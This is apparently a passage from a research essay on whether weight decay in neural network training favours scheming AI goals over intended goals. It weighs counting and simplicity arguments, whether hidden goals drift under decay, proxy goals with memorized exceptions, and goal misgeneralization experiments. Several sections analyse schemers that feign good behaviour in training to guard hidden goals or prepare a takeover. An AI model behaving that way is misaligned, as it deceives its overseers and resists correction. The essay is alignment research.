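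By one estimate, if a trillion-parameter model uses at most 1% of its parameters to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up at most about a million. A schemer also has to understand honesty in order to appear honest, so the relevant difference is in the extra parameters needed to turn a concept into a goal. Some researchers picture this step as adding a pointer to the concept. Fifty bits are enough to label 2⁵⁰ concepts, so Carlsmith estimates that a schemer's simpler pointer saves at most about 50 parameters.

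Weight decay penalizes the size of parameters, not their number. In a network, a pointer would be a set of weights that read a concept from the activations. As in fine-tuning, these weights can be small, even for a complex concept, if the network already represents it strongly for other reasons. A goal that refers to such a concept adds little to the penalty, whether it is the intended goal or a proxy.

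A schemer also has to work out that good behavior serves its goal. Let p be the cost of pointing at the intended goal, q the cost of pointing at the schemer's goal, and s the cost of this extra reasoning. The schemer is cheaper only if

q + s < p.

Since q can't be negative, s has to be smaller than p. If pointing at the intended goal already takes little weight norm, there is almost no norm left to reduce. The extra reasoning could add almost no norm, though, in a model that already plans this way for other tasks.

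All this assumes that a network keeps its goal separate from the planner that pursues it. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, doubt that it would, because a planner that can serve any goal has to keep information that is irrelevant to its current goal. Weight decay would penalize that information too, unless the training tasks are varied enough to use it.

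### Counting schemers

Belrose and Pope mainly criticize a different argument, that training will probably produce a schemer because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. They point out that the same reasoning implies that trained networks never generalize, which is false. For example, there are 100 million addition problems with two four-digit numbers, and nearly all functions that fit a training set of 992 of them fail on the rest.

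Defenders of the counting argument replied that it was reasonable to take overfitting seriously before seeing the evidence. In their view, generalization shows that training favors some functions over others, but not that it rules out schemers.

The number of schemers has little direct bearing on weight norm, because the global minimum depends on the function that needs the smallest norm, not on how many others there are. The number matters indirectly, since the smallest norm needed for any of a thousand goals is likely to be lower than the norm needed for one goal picked in advance.

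Belrose and Pope also argue that networks are biased toward functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, while a schemer has to change its behavior dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. The slope bound supports this argument for shallow networks but gives it little support for deep ones, because the minimum penalty for a sharp switch falls toward 1 as depth grows. A cue that is subtle in the input may also be strong in later layers. For instance, the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on insecure code readily learned to misbehave when a prompt resembled code.

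### Would a hidden goal drift?

Another argument is that the preference for small weights works against scheming. Many hidden goals lead to the same good behavior in training, so the loss is the same for all of them, and weight decay could slowly replace a schemer's goal with one that needs smaller weights. Dropping the hidden goal and pursuing good behavior for its own sake might need smaller weights still. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a version in which the schemer becomes a reward-seeker, because training only requires it to earn reward and its other tendencies atrophy from disuse.

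A toy calculation shows what weight decay might do. Suppose good behavior requires a total drive of 10, which can come from three features:

- the original hidden goal, with strength 1,
- another hidden goal, with strength 3, and
- the intended goal, also with strength 3.

The sum of squared weights is smallest when each weight is proportional to its feature's strength. The original goal then supplies 1/19 of the drive, while the intended goal and the other hidden goal supply 9/19 each, so weight decay weakens the original goal without removing it. If training can also adjust a weight that feeds each feature, the penalty becomes an l1 penalty. The solution with the smallest penalty then drops the original goal completely, but the penalty is the same for any split between the other two.

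Training may not reach these solutions. In a network with more than two layers, a drive that starts near zero can stay there, as small singular values do in deep linear networks. Weight decay could also move a model with the intended goal toward a proxy that needs a smaller weight norm.

The argument is stronger for machinery that never runs in training, such as steps needed only for a takeover. If its weights serve no other purpose, decay shrinks them, as in Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's proof. But they shrink slowly. With a step size of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.1, halving such a weight takes about 690,000 steps. Weights that the model also uses for ordinary planning wouldn't disappear.

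*The goal-guarding hypothesis*, another section of *Scheming AIs*, examines the opposing view that a model that plays along in training ends up with goals it would want to see promoted. Carlsmith notes a tension between this hypothesis and a strong preference for simple goals. If training keeps simplifying a schemer's goal even when the schemer plays along, and the schemer knows this, it may have no reason to play along.

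### A proxy plus its exceptions

Intended goals often come with exceptions, such as "keep promises unless someone would get hurt". Suppose a proxy approves every request, while the intended rule refuses requests in ten narrow ranges of a single input. With one hidden layer, approving everything has a weight decay penalty of zero. A dip of depth 1 that falls over a distance of 0.1 and rises over another 0.1 has a penalty of 40, so ten separate dips have a penalty of 400. If only one of the exceptions appears in the training data, fitting the data does not require the other nine, and including them would increase the penalty. A single concept that covers all ten, such as harm, could make the intended rule's penalty much smaller.

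When the data contains exceptions to the proxy, a network can learn the intended rule, or it can use the proxy and memorize the exceptions. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) compares the weight norms that these two strategies require in linear classifiers, which take the sign of a weighted sum.

Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels by their shape, which is always informative, or by the background, which usually is. Most cows stand on grass and have a shape score of 0.2 and a background score of 1. A few stand on sand and have a shape score of 1 and a background score of −1. Camels have the same scores with the signs reversed. A classifier that uses only shape needs a weight of 5 to get a margin of 1 on every example, so its squared norm is 25. A classifier with weights of 1.67 on shape and 0.67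 on background gets the same margin with a squared norm of only 3.2, but it misclassifies a cow on sand whose shape score is 0.2. If the training data include one such cow, the classifier with the smallest norm that gets a margin of 1 on every example uses shape alone.

So the intended rule can need the smallest norm, provided that the exceptions include hard cases. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the norm needed to classify images by their intended features grows with the number of images, perhaps because larger samples contain harder images. Let r be the norm needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the norm needed for all the data. If the proxy's values are 1 and −1, they prove that the proxy's weight is between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. The weight is at least 0.6 when r = 0.04, and it approaches zero as r approaches 1.

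*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) proves that the largest-margin classifier can rely more on a proxy than on the intended feature, even when the intended feature alone predicts every label. This requires a strong proxy and enough irrelevant input coordinates for the classifier to memorize the examples the proxy gets wrong. With ten such examples, 1,000 irrelevant coordinates and a proxy ten times as strong as the intended feature, a classifier that uses the proxy and memorizes the exceptions has a squared weight norm of roughly 0.05, ignoring chance overlaps between examples, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses only the intended feature.

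These results concern classifiers that fit every example, but a stronger penalty can prevent a classifier from memorizing exceptions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained image classifiers to recognize hair color, which was correlated with gender in the data. They gave rare combinations, such as blond men, extra weight in the loss. The smallest network had an error rate of 25.6% on its worst group, whereas networks large enough to fit all the training data had more than 60%. In large networks, stronger L2 regularization reduced the worst-group error but increased average error. Weak weight decay can therefore favor a proxy with memorized exceptions, while strong decay discourages that solution if the loss gives the exceptions enough weight.

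### Varying the penalty

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study how the L2 penalty affects a linear regression model's reliance on a proxy. They measure this reliance by how much the model's output correlates with the true label after they replace the intended feature with an unrelated one. Without a penalty, and with enough data for a unique best fit, the reliance is zero on average over the label noise. Adding a penalty makes it positive. They also prove that the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in a range where reliance on the proxy still rises as the penalty increases.

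For a simple case, let the label equal the intended feature, and let the proxy have a correlation of 0.9 with it. Both have variance 1. With unlimited data, minimizing the average squared error plus λ times the squared norm gives:

| λ | Weight on intended feature | Weight on proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 0.373 | 0.282 |

A squared penalty favors spreading weight across correlated features. An l1 penalty, which weight decay produces in a two-layer diagonal network, would keep the proxy's weight at zero in this example. So whether weight decay gives the proxy any weight depends on the architecture.

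Results from nonlinear networks are less direct. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), every network trained with Adam and weight decay between 0.0001 and 0.003 generalized, and none without decay did within the training budget. But the experiment compares memorizing with generalizing, not two goals. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) reports that weight decay strongly affected how much networks relied on decoy features in images. Its methods also used masks to guide the networks away from irrelevant features, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay.

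### Goals in trained agents

No published experiment seems to have measured the weight norms of competing goals in a trained agent, or varied weight decay and tracked which goal the agent learned. The best-known test environment is CoinRun, a video game that rewards an agent for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels with the coin always at the right end, then tested them with the coin elsewhere. The agents often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This happened less often when some training levels had the coin in a random place, and a commenter on Belrose and Pope's post recalls that a couple of percent of levels was enough. That fits the idea that a few informative examples can outweigh a small difference in norm, but it doesn't show which goal has the smaller norm.

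*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) varied the L2 penalty for agents trained on a fixed set of 500 CoinRun levels. It measured their scores on training and test levels, but those scores don't show whether an agent was heading for the coin or for the end of the level.

In *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization*, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. Across 100 training runs with different random seeds, most agents chose the gem. Detecting color may require smaller weights than detecting shape, since one pixel can be enough, but the agents' preference alone doesn't establish this.

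To measure the difference, one could first train some CoinRun agents with randomly placed coins and others with a reward for reaching the right-hand wall. Both groups would then continue training on the ordinary levels with the same weight decay. If their scores stayed equal and their goals stayed distinct, any gap between the weight norms they settled at would estimate how much more norm one goal requires than the other.

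A network may also use a proxy instead of the intended rule because it learns the proxy sooner. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyzes ReLU networks with one hidden layer that can use either a linear proxy or an intended rule that depends on a product of inputs. The easier the proxy is to learn, the later the network learns the intended feature. In experiments, the network kept the proxy even after learning the intended feature. In the experiments where the proxy's correlation with the label stayed fixed, separate groups of neurons computed the two features.
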